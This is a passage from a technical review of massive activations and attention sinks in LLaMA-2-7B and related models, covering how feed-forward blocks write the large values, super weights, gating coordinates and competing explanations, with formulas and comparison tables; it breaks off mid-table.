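The two tokens differ more than threefold in size, but after normalisation they enter the next block as nearly the same vector, with about 55 at one coordinate, about 32.5 at the other (with the opposite sign, judging by the averages above) and almost nothing elsewhere. The fifth largest value in that hidden state is 156.9, and if it belongs to one of these tokens, normalisation reduces it to 3.3 or 10.8, depending on which one. Still, when Sun, Chen and colleagues plotted the normalised vectors at layer 3, each of the two tokens had just two distinct non-zero entries. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the vectors of tokens with massive activations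 pointed in various directions before the block that writes the values, and had cosine similarities close to 1 after it.

Replacing 2,622 and 1,547 with the averages 2,556.8 and 1,507.0 gives 55.1 and 32.5 after normalisation, the same values as before, so the mean intervention could hardly have done harm. It confirms that the ratio between the two activations is constant, but it is a poor test of whether their overall size carries information.

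Setting the values to zero has the same side effect as clamping them in GPT-2. The token's root mean square falls from 47.6 to perhaps 0.3, so its ordinary entries come out of normalization about 160 times larger than they otherwise would. The later layers lose a constant and also receive the word's full contents, which normally barely reach them. The experiment cannot show which of these changes causes the collapse.

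### From the shared vector to the attention sink

A key is a weighted sum of the columns of the matrix $W_k$, with one column for each coordinate of the normalised vector. An ordinary token's key mixes all 4,096 columns. For a token with massive activations, only two of them matter:

$$k^* \approx 55\, g_a w_a - 32.5\, g_b w_b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the two massive coordinates, $w_a$ and $w_b$ are their columns, $g_a$ and $g_b$ are the learned scales, and the signs follow the averages above. Nothing in this expression depends on the text. Each head therefore has a fixed key $k^*$, and the starting token and the first full stop both carry it.

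The rotation that encodes position still acts on $k^*$, and could explain why attention goes to the start of the text. Kiya and colleagues tested this by giving the first token's key the rotation of a random later position. In LLaMA-2-7B, the share of heads with a sink on that token fell from 93.1% to 92.7%.

Sun, Chen and colleagues averaged the pre-softmax attention scores over all heads in each layer, using a prompt that introduces multiple-choice questions about machine learning. Layer 3 is the first layer whose input contains the massive activations, and from there onwards attention concentrated on the two tokens that have them, as expected from the arithmetic. Scores between ordinary tokens were mostly negative, while scores for those two tokens were slightly positive.

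Slightly positive scores can win nearly all the attention because the softmax exponentiates them. If one token's score exceeds those of $n$ others by $\Delta$, its share of the attention is

$$p = \frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta} + n}.$$

To receive 90% of the attention, a sink must have an attention score about 6.3 higher than the other tokens' scores when there are 63 of them, and about 10.5 higher when there are 4,095. The required gap grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, so a fixed key can remain a sink in very long texts.

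Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found that the first token's keys in Llama-3-8B are much shorter than other tokens' keys, despite its massive activations. An attention score is the product of the query's length, the key's length and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The first token still gets high scores because its key points in nearly the same direction as most queries.

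A sink also requires other tokens whose hidden states differ from its own. Gu and colleagues found sinks on the first token in 92% of LLaMA-2-7B's heads for ordinary text and 90% for random tokens, but in none for a single token repeated 64 times. They proved that in models of this design the repeated tokens all have identical hidden states, so all of them have massive activations. If 64 tokens share the same key and attention spreads evenly, the first token receives about 7% on average, far below the 30% threshold for a sink. In LLaMA-2-7B and two other models, Kiya and colleagues found that inserting one different token near the start consistently restored the sinks. Massive activations then occurred only on the tokens before the interruption or on the first token itself.

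All this makes it likely that the massive activations cause the sinks in LLaMA-2-7B, as Sun, Chen and colleagues conclude, although they do not report what happens to attention when they remove the values. The closest direct test is Li's, in which clamping the massive coordinates in Llama-3-8B removed the sink. Sinks do not always depend on massive activations, since models trained with a different normalisation develop sinks without them.

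### Why some heads form sinks and others do not

Every head in a layer receives the same normalised vector, but some heads give it little attention because each head's weights place $k^*$ differently relative to its queries. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the keys of tokens with massive activations usually occupy only one or two dimensions of a head's key space, which has 128 dimensions in LLaMA-2-7B. In a head with a sink, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this small region than to the keys of other ordinary tokens. In a head without a sink, the queries are about equally close to both, and the attention scores depend on the words.

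They illustrate this with one head of each kind, drawn in two dimensions by t-SNE, a method that preserves neighbourhoods better than distances. The pictures alone are weak evidence. Stronger evidence comes from 7-billion-parameter models that they trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens. If a sink depends on keeping $k^*$ apart from the other keys, heads with few dimensions should be less able to form one. With 32 heads per layer, the sink ratio rose from 4.1% with 8 dimensions per head to 46.0% with 128. Larger heads also made the models better overall, so a second series kept the number of heads times their dimension at 4,096. The ratio still rose, from 11.0% with 512 heads of 8 dimensions to 52.1% with 16 heads of 256.

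A head's behaviour can also depend on the text. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) describes a head in layer 17 of LLaMA-2-7B that is active on computer code from GitHub and dormant on Wikipedia articles, where its attention goes to the sink.

They reproduced this behaviour in a one-layer transformer with a single head, trained on an artificial task with 64 different characters. After most characters, the next one followed fixed probabilities that depended only on the current character. After any of three trigger characters, the correct next character was a copy of the one before the trigger. The feed-forward block learned the probabilities and the head learned the copying. On a trigger, the head attended to the preceding character. On all other characters, it had nothing to contribute and attended to the BOS token at the start. That token's value vector had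 become the smallest of all, so attending to it added almost nothing.

### What attending to a sink adds

If a head gives a total weight $s_i$ to the tokens with massive activations, its output for token $i$ is

$$o_i \approx s_i\, v^* + (1 - s_i)\, \bar{v}_i,$$

where $v^*$ is the value vector that these tokens share and $\bar{v}_i$ is the average value of the remaining tokens, weighted by the attention they receive. Two readings of massive activations come from the two halves of this expression.

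For the prompt "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", Sun, Chen and colleagues separated the contribution of "Summer" and the first full stop to the attention output from that of all other tokens. This contribution was nearly identical for all later tokens. They then tested four other short prompts at layers 3, 15 and 30, and within each layer the contribution again looked much the same across prompts. This suggests that massive activations let a head add a constant vector to its output, although LLaMA-2's attention has no parameter for one. When they retrained GPT-2 with an explicit learned key and value in each head, its massive activations disappeared, which fits this reading well.

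However, the term $s_i v^*$ is constant only if $s_i$ is. The head in layer 17 gives the sink a large weight on Wikipedia and a small one on code, so for that head the direction is fixed but the strength depends on the text. In their survey, Su and colleagues record a related interpretation in which the large values serve as "context-aware scaling factors". The five prompts were all short everyday sentences, so they would probably not reveal this dependence on the text.

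The constant may also be very small. In Llama-3-8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vectors, like its keys, are much shorter than those of other tokens. Normalisation alone cannot produce this, because in a model with 4,096 coordinates it gives every vector a length of 64 before the learned scales are applied, including the one with just two large entries. The value vectors are short because training made the weights applied to those coordinates small. Gu and colleagues therefore describe the first token as a bias on the keys, which stores surplus attention without contributing to the output. The removal experiment in LLaMA-2-7B does not show whether the model needs a constant or a near-zero vector, since setting the massive activations to zero would destroy either.

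### Limits on mixing

The second half of the expression suggests a different purpose for the sink. A head that gives 90% of its attention to the sink reduces the influence of all other tokens to a tenth. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue that this reduction is the sink's main purpose. Attention averages value vectors, and a deep model repeats this dozens of times. With enough averaging, the vectors of different tokens become so similar that the model can no longer tell them apart. The researchers call this over-mixing. When the sink has a short value vector, a head that attends mostly to it adds almost nothing to each token's vector, so each token keeps more of its own content.

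Their most direct test used Google's Gemma 7B. They changed one word of a prompt and measured how far the change spread to the vectors of other tokens, with and without the BOS token on which Gemma's sink sits. The change spread further without the BOS token, as the theory predicts, but removing it also gives Gemma a kind of input that was absent from its training. Their own small models that were trained with a BOS token always in front lost their sinks and predicted text far worse when it was missing. Some of the extra spread in Gemma could come from this general disruption.

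Over-mixing should be a bigger danger in deeper models and longer texts, and Barbero and colleagues looked at both. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads with a strong sink rises from about 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model to about 78% in the 405-billion-parameter model. The larger model is wider as well as deeper, so depth may not be the reason. In small models they trained themselves, sinks were more common when the training texts were longer.

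The training runs of Sun, Canziani and colleagues fit this less well. Raising the maximum text length from 256 to 4,096 tokens increased the sink ratio only from 42.1% to 46.0%. When they trained a model to predict only the tokens beyond the first 1,024, the ratio fell to 13.0%, even though every prediction followed a long text and the danger of over-mixing should have been greatest. The massive activations in that model grew to 38,470. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help heads concentrate on nearby words by absorbing attention that would otherwise go to distant words. However, they measure the sink ratio on texts of 64 tokens, and the model with the 13.0% ratio was never trained to predict tokens that early in a text. Its low ratio may be a poor guide to its behaviour at the positions it was trained to predict.

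These arguments do not explain why the activations are massive, because a sink needs only a suitable key and a short value. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (ICML 2026) proposes that sinks limit mixing among the ordinary tokens, while massive activations limit mixing between the sink token and the rest. The worked example above shows how massive activations could do this in LLaMA-2-7B. An ordinary entry of the starting token shrinks from 0.2 to 0.004, so a head can give that token nearly all its attention without copying the word "Summer" into every later position.

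The evidence for this division comes from an intervention in which removing the sink token's value vector was enough to bring the sinks back, even with massive activations entirely suppressed. This result fits the view that massive activations make the token harmless to attend to better than the view that they are needed to attract attention. It also brings the account closer to the bias reading, since in both, massive activations replace one token's content with something that does not depend on the text.

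*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) links massive activations to how much models mix tokens at different depths. In models from 410 million to 120 billion parameters, sinks appear in the same middle layers where the BOS token's vector becomes very large and the hidden state becomes compressed, so that a few directions account for most of its variation. The paper proposes that models mix tokens broadly in the early layers and little in the middle ones, then refine them selectively at the end.

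The compression is partly due to arithmetic, as the paper's proof implies. In LLaMA-2-7B, the token with the larger pair of values has a vector of length 3,044. If 100 ordinary tokens have vectors of length 19 (a root mean square of 0.3), that token accounts for 99.6% of the sum of squares over all 101 tokens. The hidden state would count as highly compressed even if the ordinary tokens were as varied as ever, so the measure by itself is not evidence that they mix less.

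In *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, Chen and Yao (2026) look for the reason in training instead. In the backward pass, a token's value vector receives the sum of the gradients from all the tokens that attended to it, weighted by their attention, so a sink collects gradient from the whole text. RMSNorm weakens the gradient more for larger vectors, so a token with a root mean square of 47.6 passes back about 160 times less gradient than one at 0.3. Chen and Yao propose that massive activations grow because they reduce this gradient, which would make them a consequence of sinks rather than their cause.

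To test the idea, they trained Llama-style models with about 0.1 and 0.3 billion parameters in which each head rescales its value vectors:

$$\hat{v} = \frac{\|v\|^2}{\|v\|^2 + C}\, v.$$

The rescaling leaves long value vectors almost unchanged but further shrinks short ones, like those of a sink, along with the gradient that flows back through them. The models kept their sinks, while the first token's vector grew much less than usual. This supports the gradient account, but the ICML paper would also predict it. The rescaling pushes the sink's value vector towards zero in the forward pass, so massive activations are no longer needed to suppress the token's contribution. Rescaling the gradient but not the forward pass would separate the two explanations.

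## LLaMA-2-7B: how one feed-forward block writes the large values

In LLaMA-2-7B, the feed-forward block of layer 2 writes the massive activations and that of layer 31 cancels them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues call such blocks step-up and step-down blocks, respectively. Before the step-up block, the vectors of the starting token and the first full stop contain nothing unusual. Six other Llama and Qwen models show the same pattern. Each has one or two step-up blocks, all of them feed-forward blocks in early layers. Their step-down blocks are near the end and include some attention blocks.

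A feed-forward block processes each token's vector separately. An explanation therefore has to show how the block's weights can turn moderate inputs into values in the thousands, and why this happens for only a few tokens.

### An amplifier for one direction

LLaMA-2's feed-forward blocks use a design called SwiGLU. The block multiplies the normalised vector $x$ by two matrices, which gives two lists of 11,008 numbers. It passes one list through a nonlinear function, SiLU, multiplies the two lists entry by entry and projects the result back to 4,096 coordinates:

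$$F(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Each of the 11,008 positions is a neuron. Neuron $i$ has a row $g_i$ in the gate matrix, a row $u_i$ in the up matrix and a column in the down-projection $W_{\text{down}}$. The entry $D_{ki}$ of that column determines how strongly the neuron writes to coordinate $k$.

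SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. Using 1,024 sentences of web text, Sun, Canziani and colleagues compared the gate list before and after SiLU in the step-up and step-down blocks of LLaMA-2-7B. For tokens that develop massive activations, its direction and length stayed largely the same. They therefore replaced $\mathrm{SiLU}(z)$ with $z$, which makes each neuron's output a product of two linear functions of $x$. Coordinate $k$ of the block's output is then

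$$y_k \approx \sum_i D_{ki}\,(g_i\cdot x)(u_i\cdot x) = x^{\top} S_k\, x, \qquad S_k = \tfrac12\sum_i D_{ki}\,\big(g_i u_i^{\top} + u_i g_i^{\top}\big).$$

This is a quadratic form, so doubling $x$ quadruples the output. The matrix $S_k$ is symmetric, which means that it has perpendicular unit eigenvectors $s_{k,j}$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_{k,j}$, and the quadratic form splits into separate squares:

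$$x^{\top} S_k\, x = \sum_j \lambda_{k,j}\,(s_{k,j}\cdot x)^2 .$$

For most coordinates, no eigenvalue stands out. For the coordinates with massive activations, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found one eigenvalue that was orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Its eigenvector $s_*$ was also nearly the same for all these coordinates. If $\lambda_k$ is the large eigenvalue and $\theta$ is the angle between $x$ and $s_*$, then

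$$y_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s_*\cdot x)^2 = \lambda_k\, d\,\cos^2\theta .$$

The last step holds because RMSNorm gives every vector a length of $\sqrt d$ once its learned scales are folded into the weight matrices. The paper omits the squares in this step and prints $\lambda_k\sqrt d\cos\theta$, which must be a mistake. With 4,096 coordinates and a cosine of 0.5, $\lambda_k$ should be multiplied by 1,024, but the printed formula multiplies it by 32.

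The single large eigenvalue can be traced to the weights of individual neurons. For a neuron with gate row $g$ and up row $u$, the matrix $\tfrac12(g u^{\top}+u g^{\top})$ has at most two non-zero eigenvalues, $\tfrac12(g\cdot u \pm \|g\|\|u\|)$. If $g$ and $u$ point the same way, one of the two is zero and the neuron responds to a single direction. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the neurons feeding the massive coordinates have nearly parallel gate and up rows and unusually large down-projection entries $D_{ki}$. For such a neuron $i$, the large eigenvalue is $\lambda_k \approx D_{ki}\|g_i\|\|u_i\|$.

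Most of the known patterns follow from this formula. Massive activations occupy few coordinates because few coordinates have a large $\lambda_k$, and they appear together because those coordinates share the trigger direction $s_*$. The ratio between two of them is $\lambda_a/\lambda_b$, which doesn't depend on the token, so in LLaMA-2-7B the two values on one token can be three times as large as those on another while their ratio stays at about 1.7.

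The formula also explains why so few tokens are affected. In 4,096 dimensions, a vector with a random direction has an average $\cos^2\theta$ of 1/4,096, so $d\cos^2\theta$ averages 1. For a token whose cosine with $s_*$ is 0.5, it is 1,024. The real block responds to $x$ but not to $-x$, because the gate inputs for $-x$ are negative and SiLU reduces them to almost nothing. The squared formula omits this difference and gives the same value for both.

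*A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, a 2026 paper on the layer where massive activations emerge, identifies the feed-forward block as their main source and the RMSNorm before it as a regulator of their size. This is expected from a quadratic response, since a learned scale that doubles the input along $s_*$ makes the output four times as large.

SwiGLU makes massive activations easy to produce but isn't necessary for them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different feed-forward designs. The largest activation was 3,818 with SwiGLU and 3,369 with the simpler GeLU design, which has no separate gate. It was 688 with a single linear layer and 637 with extra attention blocks in place of all feed-forward blocks. In these last two models, the values built up over several layers instead of appearing in one.

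### A linear account of the same two layers

In *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2025) identified the same two layers by a different method. They approximated each layer with a matrix, as if a token passed through the model alone, and calculated the output direction that the matrix amplifies most. They compared this direction with the average direction of vectors longer than 500 in 1,000 Wikipedia passages. These long vectors differed from one another by only 3.1 degrees on average. The calculated direction was 6.1 degrees from their average for layer 2 and 2.9 degrees for layer 31. The layers in between barely changed the long vectors.

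Layer 31 removes the values because the matrix that describes what it adds has a large negative eigenvalue along this direction. If the layer adds roughly $-x$ to a vector $x$ in that direction, the two nearly cancel.

The size of the subtraction is harder to explain. The feed-forward block of layer 31 receives a normalised copy of each vector, and normalisation turns both 2,622 and 802 into about 55. To cancel both values, the block would have to turn nearly identical inputs into outputs that differ threefold. A quadratic form gives nearly the same output for both, and a matrix applied to the unnormalised vectors avoids the problem only by leaving out the normalisation.

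A matrix can't reproduce a quadratic response, but Wang and colleagues' linear approximation of the layer 2 feed-forward block does isolate the input direction that triggers the large values. When they passed perpendicular directions through the actual block, only one produced a very long output vector. Just before the block, tokens in first position had a component of about 1.5 along this direction. The same tokens in second position had a much smaller component, except for a few such as the full stop.

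The block increased the average length of first-position vectors from 3.49 to 932. A component of 1.5 in a vector of length 3.49 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.43. If this direction is $s_*$, then $d\cos^2\theta$ is about 760, compared with 1 for a random direction. When Wang and colleagues removed the component before the block, the long vectors disappeared and the model generated poor text.

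### Why the starting token triggers the block

The starting token can attend only to itself, so every head gives it a weight of exactly one. The queries and keys then make no difference, and the attention block's output is a fixed linear function of the token's normalised vector:

$$\mathrm{Attn}(x) = \sum_{m} W_O^{(m)} W_V^{(m)}\, x = Mx,$$

where $W_V^{(m)}$ computes the value vector in head $m$ and $W_O^{(m)}$ projects it back to the residual stream. The matrix $M$ is the same for every text. For later tokens, attention mixes in the values of other tokens. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that the fixed map steers the starting token towards $s_*$, so LLaMA-2-7B needs no equivalent of the stored position vector that has this role in GPT-2.

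In LLaMA-2-7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary (99.65%) develop massive activations when placed in first position. The proportion was above 98% in all seven Llama and Qwen models tested, although the same tokens rarely develop massive activations later in a text. Most of the exceptions are rare characters from scripts with little training data. Their embeddings are still close to the random values they had before training, probably because training seldom updated them.

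These exceptions suggest that the fixed map isn't the whole explanation. A linear map sends opposite vectors to opposite vectors, so it cannot turn every possible embedding towards the same side of $s_*$. Either the trained embeddings share some property that makes the map turn them the same way, or the nonlinear feed-forward block of layer 1 helps. Wang and colleagues put random embeddings in first position. After layer 2, the resulting vectors were longer than those of ordinary later tokens, whose lengths averaged about 47, but some were still shorter than the vectors of trained tokens. These results suggest that both position and training contribute.

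Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, found that LLaMA-2's first attention block already puts the vectors of starting tokens and later tokens on opposite sides of a flat boundary. The gate row of a single neuron in layer 1's feed-forward block separates the two groups perfectly. A neuron in layer 2 then adds the large values. When the researchers set that neuron's output to zero, the starting token's vector became much shorter.

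Long runs of one repeated word provide a natural test of the explanation. If all the tokens that a head attends to have the same value vector $v$, its output is

$$\sum_j w_j v = v,$$

whatever the weights $w_j$ are, because they add up to one. Each token in the run then gets the same output as a token that attends only to itself. Yona and colleagues put a BOS token and a short prefix before 500 repetitions of a word. As the run grew, the prefix's share of the attention shrank, and the first attention block's output approached its output for the same word alone. The repeated tokens also developed very long vectors like that of the BOS token, and zeroing the same neuron shortened both.

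This agrees with the experiment by Kiya and colleagues in which a token in 16th position developed massive activations once it could attend only to itself. Their test is more direct because it changes what a token can attend to without changing the words. Together, the two experiments show that the block responds to the result of a token attending only to itself, not to first position as such.

None of this explains why training would put the large values on the starting token. Sun, Chen and colleagues suggest the reason is that all later tokens can attend to it. A constant stored there would be available throughout the text, whereas one stored on the tenth token would be unavailable to the first nine.

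### Full stops and newlines

The first full stop or newline in LLaMA-2-7B has massive activations even though it can attend to earlier tokens. Sun, Canziani and colleagues propose that it still attends mostly to itself. RMSNorm gives all vectors the same length and then multiplies each entry by a learned scale, so the longest results come from vectors whose large entries coincide with the large scales. In the early attention blocks, the embeddings of delimiter tokens have nearly the same direction as the vector of scales. Their scaled vectors are therefore unusually long, which increases their attention scores with themselves. In many heads, attention would then apply almost the same fixed linear map to a full stop as to a starting token.

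Wang and colleagues disagree about the role of attention. They removed every attention block from LLaMA-2-7B and passed each vocabulary token through the rest of the model by itself. The five tokens with the longest vectors after layer 2 included the full stop, the newline, the Chinese full stop and the BOS token. If delimiters had to attend to themselves to reach the trigger direction, removing attention should have kept their vectors from becoming this long. Their embeddings, with some contribution from the feed-forward block of layer 1, seem to be enough.

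But attention must matter in the intact model, because only the first full stop in a text develops massive activations. LLaMA-2-7B adds no position vector to its embeddings, so without attention every full stop would have the same vector, and either all or none would develop massive activations. Later full stops must receive something through attention that keeps them away from the trigger direction. The first full stop's attention to itself may matter mainly because it keeps out the content of other tokens.

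Experiments with the BOS token in *House of Cards* by Oh, Shin and Oh (2024) fit this interpretation. When they placed a BOS token after the first full stop, it developed no massive activations in LLaMA-2-7B, even though its embedding alone is enough to produce them in Wang and colleagues' test. However, a BOS token at the start of the text did not suppress the massive activations of the first full stop, although it did suppress those of the word that had previously come first.

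In the hidden state discussed in the previous section, the larger values very probably belong to the delimiter and the smaller ones to the starting token. One token has values of 2,622 and 1,547, and the other has 802 and 477.3. The second pair gives a vector of length 933, and Wang and colleagues measured an average length of 932 for tokens in first position. For the amplifier to produce an output 3.3 times as large for the delimiter, the delimiter's component along $s_*$ need be only 1.8 times that of the starting token.

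### One input coordinate as the gate

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* that a single coordinate of the feed-forward block's input controls whether massive activations appear. This is coordinate 310 in LLaMA-2-7B and coordinate 894 in LLaMA-3.2-1B, the small model they studied most closely.

They first gave LLaMA-3.2-1B short sequences of five random tokens without a BOS token. In one example, the starting token had a value of 8.8 at coordinate 894 when it entered the feed-forward block of layer 2, and none of its other values exceeded 2 in size. The four later tokens had values between −0.8 and 1.0 at that coordinate. Only the starting token developed massive activations.

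They then fed the block random vectors with a few large entries. Moving the largest entry to coordinate 894 produced massive activations, but moving it to coordinate 0 or 1742 did not. The output grew with the entry at coordinate 894, rising from about 40 to 400 as they drew the inputs from distributions with more extreme values. Since the vectors were random, the effect must come from the block's weights and not from any property of real text.

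Mao and colleagues also derived the output for a very large value. Let $t$ be the value at input coordinate $c$, and keep all other coordinates fixed. As $t$ grows, the gate input of neuron $i$ approaches $G_{ic}\,t$, where $G_{ic}$ is an entry of the gate matrix. SiLU passes this on if it is positive and reduces it to almost zero if it is negative. With $U_{ic}$ for the entry of the up matrix and $D_i$ for the neuron's column in the down-projection, the output becomes

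$$F(x) \approx t^2 \sum_{i:\,G_{ic}>0} G_{ic}\,U_{ic}\,D_i .$$

The output is thus a fixed mixture of columns multiplied by $t^2$. For coordinate 894 in LLaMA-3.2-1B, almost all of the mixture comes from one column, which has 99.98% of the sum of squared weights when each weight includes the column's length. Nearly all of that column's size is in a few entries, at the coordinates where the massive activations appear.

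They repeated the analysis in five more models and checked whether SiLU leaves the starting token's gate list unchanged, as Sun, Canziani and colleagues assume in their derivation. If it does, the figures in the last two columns of the table should both be 1.

| Model | Layer | Gating coordinate | Sign | Main neurons | Cosine before and after SiLU | Length after SiLU ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
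| LLaMA-2-7B | 2 | 310 | + | 10411, 7890 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | 894 | + | 1417 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 2 | 717 | + | 2427, 198 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 3 | 2 | − | 0, 2 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| QwQ-32B | 5 | 4626 | − | 11696, 1368 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 | 1395 | − | 5601, 3295, 3750 | 0.23 | 0.16 |

Mao and colleagues conclude that the assumption approximately holds only for LLaMA-2-7B. DeepSeek-R1-8B, a Llama model fine-tuned by DeepSeek, comes close, so whether LLaMA-2-7B is the only one depends on the threshold chosen. The assumption clearly fails for QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-1.5B.

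The quadratic response still holds in Mao and colleagues' account despite that failure. The check covers the whole gate list, with thousands of neurons, but only a few of them write the massive activations. SiLU could suppress most of the list and still pass on the large positive inputs of those few. Their derivation relies on this, because it replaces $\mathrm{SiLU}(z)$ with $z$ for every neuron whose gate input is large and positive. The check does rule out using one formula for all neurons at once in the Qwen models, as in the matrix $S_k$.

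One experiment weakens the claim that a single coordinate is in control. Mao and colleagues gave LLaMA-3.2-1B ten ordinary sentences, overwrote the starting token's value at coordinate 894 before the feed-forward block of layer 2, and measured the average attention that token received in layer 3. The average was 0.89 at the coordinate's normal value of 8.81, and it stayed near 0.89 when they set the coordinate to zero or to negative values down to −2.5. It fell to 0.46 only at −7.5 and below. Part of that 0.46 doesn't reflect a sink, because the average includes the starting token's attention to itself, which is always one. Evenly spread attention in a ten-token sentence would give an average of 0.29.

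In the example from Mao and colleagues, the later tokens had no massive activations, and their value was typically zero. Yet they report that the starting token keeps both its massive activations and its sink when its value is zero. The rest of the starting token's vector must therefore push the block in the same direction.

A trigger direction with a large component at coordinate 894 and smaller ones elsewhere would explain this. The gate input would then be the sum of a contribution from coordinate 894 and one from all the other coordinates, and the gate would close only when coordinate 894's contribution was negative enough to outweigh the rest. If the gate closes when coordinate 894 is between −2.5 and −7.5, that coordinate normally supplies between 54% and 78% of the gate input. With the coordinate set to zero, the squared response would still be 5 to 21% of its usual size. That is probably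 enough to maintain the sink, because normalisation removes most of the difference between a large value and a very large one.

On this reading, the two accounts describe the same mechanism, in which a step-up block responds to the square of its input along one direction and writes a pattern with fixed proportions. Mao and colleagues add that this direction lies mostly along one coordinate, and their formula also works for models in which SiLU changes most of the gate list. The version by Sun, Canziani and colleagues handles the contribution from the remaining coordinates better. Neither account explains why particular coordinates are selected during training, but Pythia's training runs help to answer that question.

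### Single weights that a model cannot do without

The amplifier depends on a few neurons, so damaging their weights should have a large effect. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that changing one weight can be enough. They ran a single prompt through each model and looked for extreme values entering and leaving the down-projections. The position of the extreme input identifies a neuron, and the position of the extreme output identifies a coordinate. They call the weight that connects the two a super weight.

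In LLaMA-2-7B, the super weight connects neuron 7890 in layer 2 to coordinate 2533, one of the two massive coordinates. The method for finding super weights selects the largest output, so coordinate 2533 is presumably the one that averages 2,557. The chat version has its super weight in the same place. Neuron 7890 also appears in the analyses by Mao and colleagues and by Oh and colleagues.

Yu and colleagues measured how removing a super weight affects LLaMA-7B, the predecessor of LLaMA-2-7B. The accuracy figures are averages over seven tests of reasoning and language understanding.

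| Change to LLaMA-7B | Average accuracy | WikiText perplexity | C4 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.11% | 5.67 | 7.08 |
| 7,000 other large weights set to zero | 69.22% | 6.08 | 7.57 |
| Super weight set to zero | 35.14% | 1,211 | 764 |
| Super weight set to zero, massive activation restored | 50.09% | 721 | 476 |

Some of the 7,000 other weights were larger than the super weight, so size alone doesn't explain the damage. Without its super weight, the model predicts common function words and punctuation more often. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", it normally gives "cold" a probability of 81.4%, but without the super weight the most likely next word is "the", at 9.0%.

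Removing the weight reduced the massive activation by 75%. Even a partial reduction could do a lot of harm, because it changes the ratio between massive coordinates. If the value of 2,622 in LLaMA-2-7B fell by three quarters and the 1,547 in the same vector stayed the same, the first would be about 25 after normalisation instead of 55, and the second about 59 instead of 32.5. The vector would turn by about 37 degrees, and every later head would compute a different key from it.

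Yu and colleagues calculate that restoring the activation recovers about 42% of the lost accuracy. That may be too high, because on two of the seven tests the restored scores match the original model's to the second decimal place, which looks like an error in the table. On the other five, the recovery is about 31%. Measured by the logarithm of WikiText perplexity, it is only about 10%. The super weight must therefore do more than produce one massive activation, and Yu and colleagues point out that it affects the same coordinate on every token.

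Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, set the published super weights to zero in five models: OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B, Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Perplexity rose by orders of magnitude in all five, from 9.59 to 42,024 in OLMo-7B. In five other models they chose weights by size alone, and removing these had no measurable effect. Size alone is not enough because, by the amplifier formula, a large entry $D_{ki}$ in the down-projection writes a large value only if its neuron also receives a large input. They also ran 1,000 passages through OLMo-1B and found that the same nine weights produced the largest spikes in every passage, so the weights responsible do not depend on the prompt.

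Oh and colleagues removed the neurons' inputs instead. They ranked the neurons in the step-up block by the size of their output for a BOS token at the start of the text, and called the gate and up rows of the top few "massive weights". In LLaMA-2-7B, the top two neurons are 7890 and 10411, the same pair that Mao and colleagues identified from the weights. Oh and colleagues then compared setting the gate and up rows of the top five neurons to zero with setting all the other rows of those two matrices to zero. The table shows average accuracy on five tests for three larger or newer Llama models.

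| Model | Unchanged | Top five neurons removed | Only top five neurons kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 73.0% | 39.4% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 80.1% | 38.9% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 81.3% | 38.1% | 76.4% |

In Llama-3-8B, the top five neurons account for about 0.0005% of the model's parameters, yet removing them does far more damage than removing all the other neurons in the block. Removing the top three also clearly lowers accuracy in the Llama-2 models. In Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters, keeping just one neuron almost restores the original accuracy. On these tests, the step-up block therefore contributes little beyond writing the massive activations.

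Oh and colleagues conclude that pre-training concentrates mainly on the massive weights, but their experiment can't support that because it changes only one block. Multiple-choice accuracy also understates the damage. With only the top five neurons kept, Llama-3-8B's average perplexity on three text datasets rises from 8.2 to 21.0, so the block's other neurons still help predict ordinary text.

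## LLaMA-2-13B, LLaMA-2-70B, Mistral and Mixtral: the same kind of value on different tokens

The close relatives of LLaMA-2-7B also have massive activations that appear in an early layer at a few fixed coordinates. The tokens where they occur vary much more between models. In LLaMA-2-13B they occur only at the starting token, while in Mixtral-8x7B they can also occur at full stops, commas and words such as "and".

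The table combines numbers for texts without a BOS token from Sun, Chen and colleagues; Sun, Canziani and colleagues; and Oh and colleagues. A dash means the papers show the number only in a plot.

| Model | Coordinates | Tokens | First layer | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 1415, 2533 | Starting token, first full stop or newline | 2 | 2,556.8 (average) |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 2100, 4743 | Starting token | 4 | −1,277.5 (average) |
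| LLaMA-2-70B | – | Starting token, delimiters, some words and digits | 9 | Above 15,000 in size |
| Llama-3-8B | 788, 1384, 4062 | Starting token | 2 | – |
| Llama-3-70B | – | Starting token, perhaps commas | 4 | – |
| Mistral-7B | 2070 | Delimiters, some words; starting token disputed | 2 | About a tenth of Mixtral's |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2070, 3398 | Delimiters, some words; starting token disputed | 2 | 7,100 in size |

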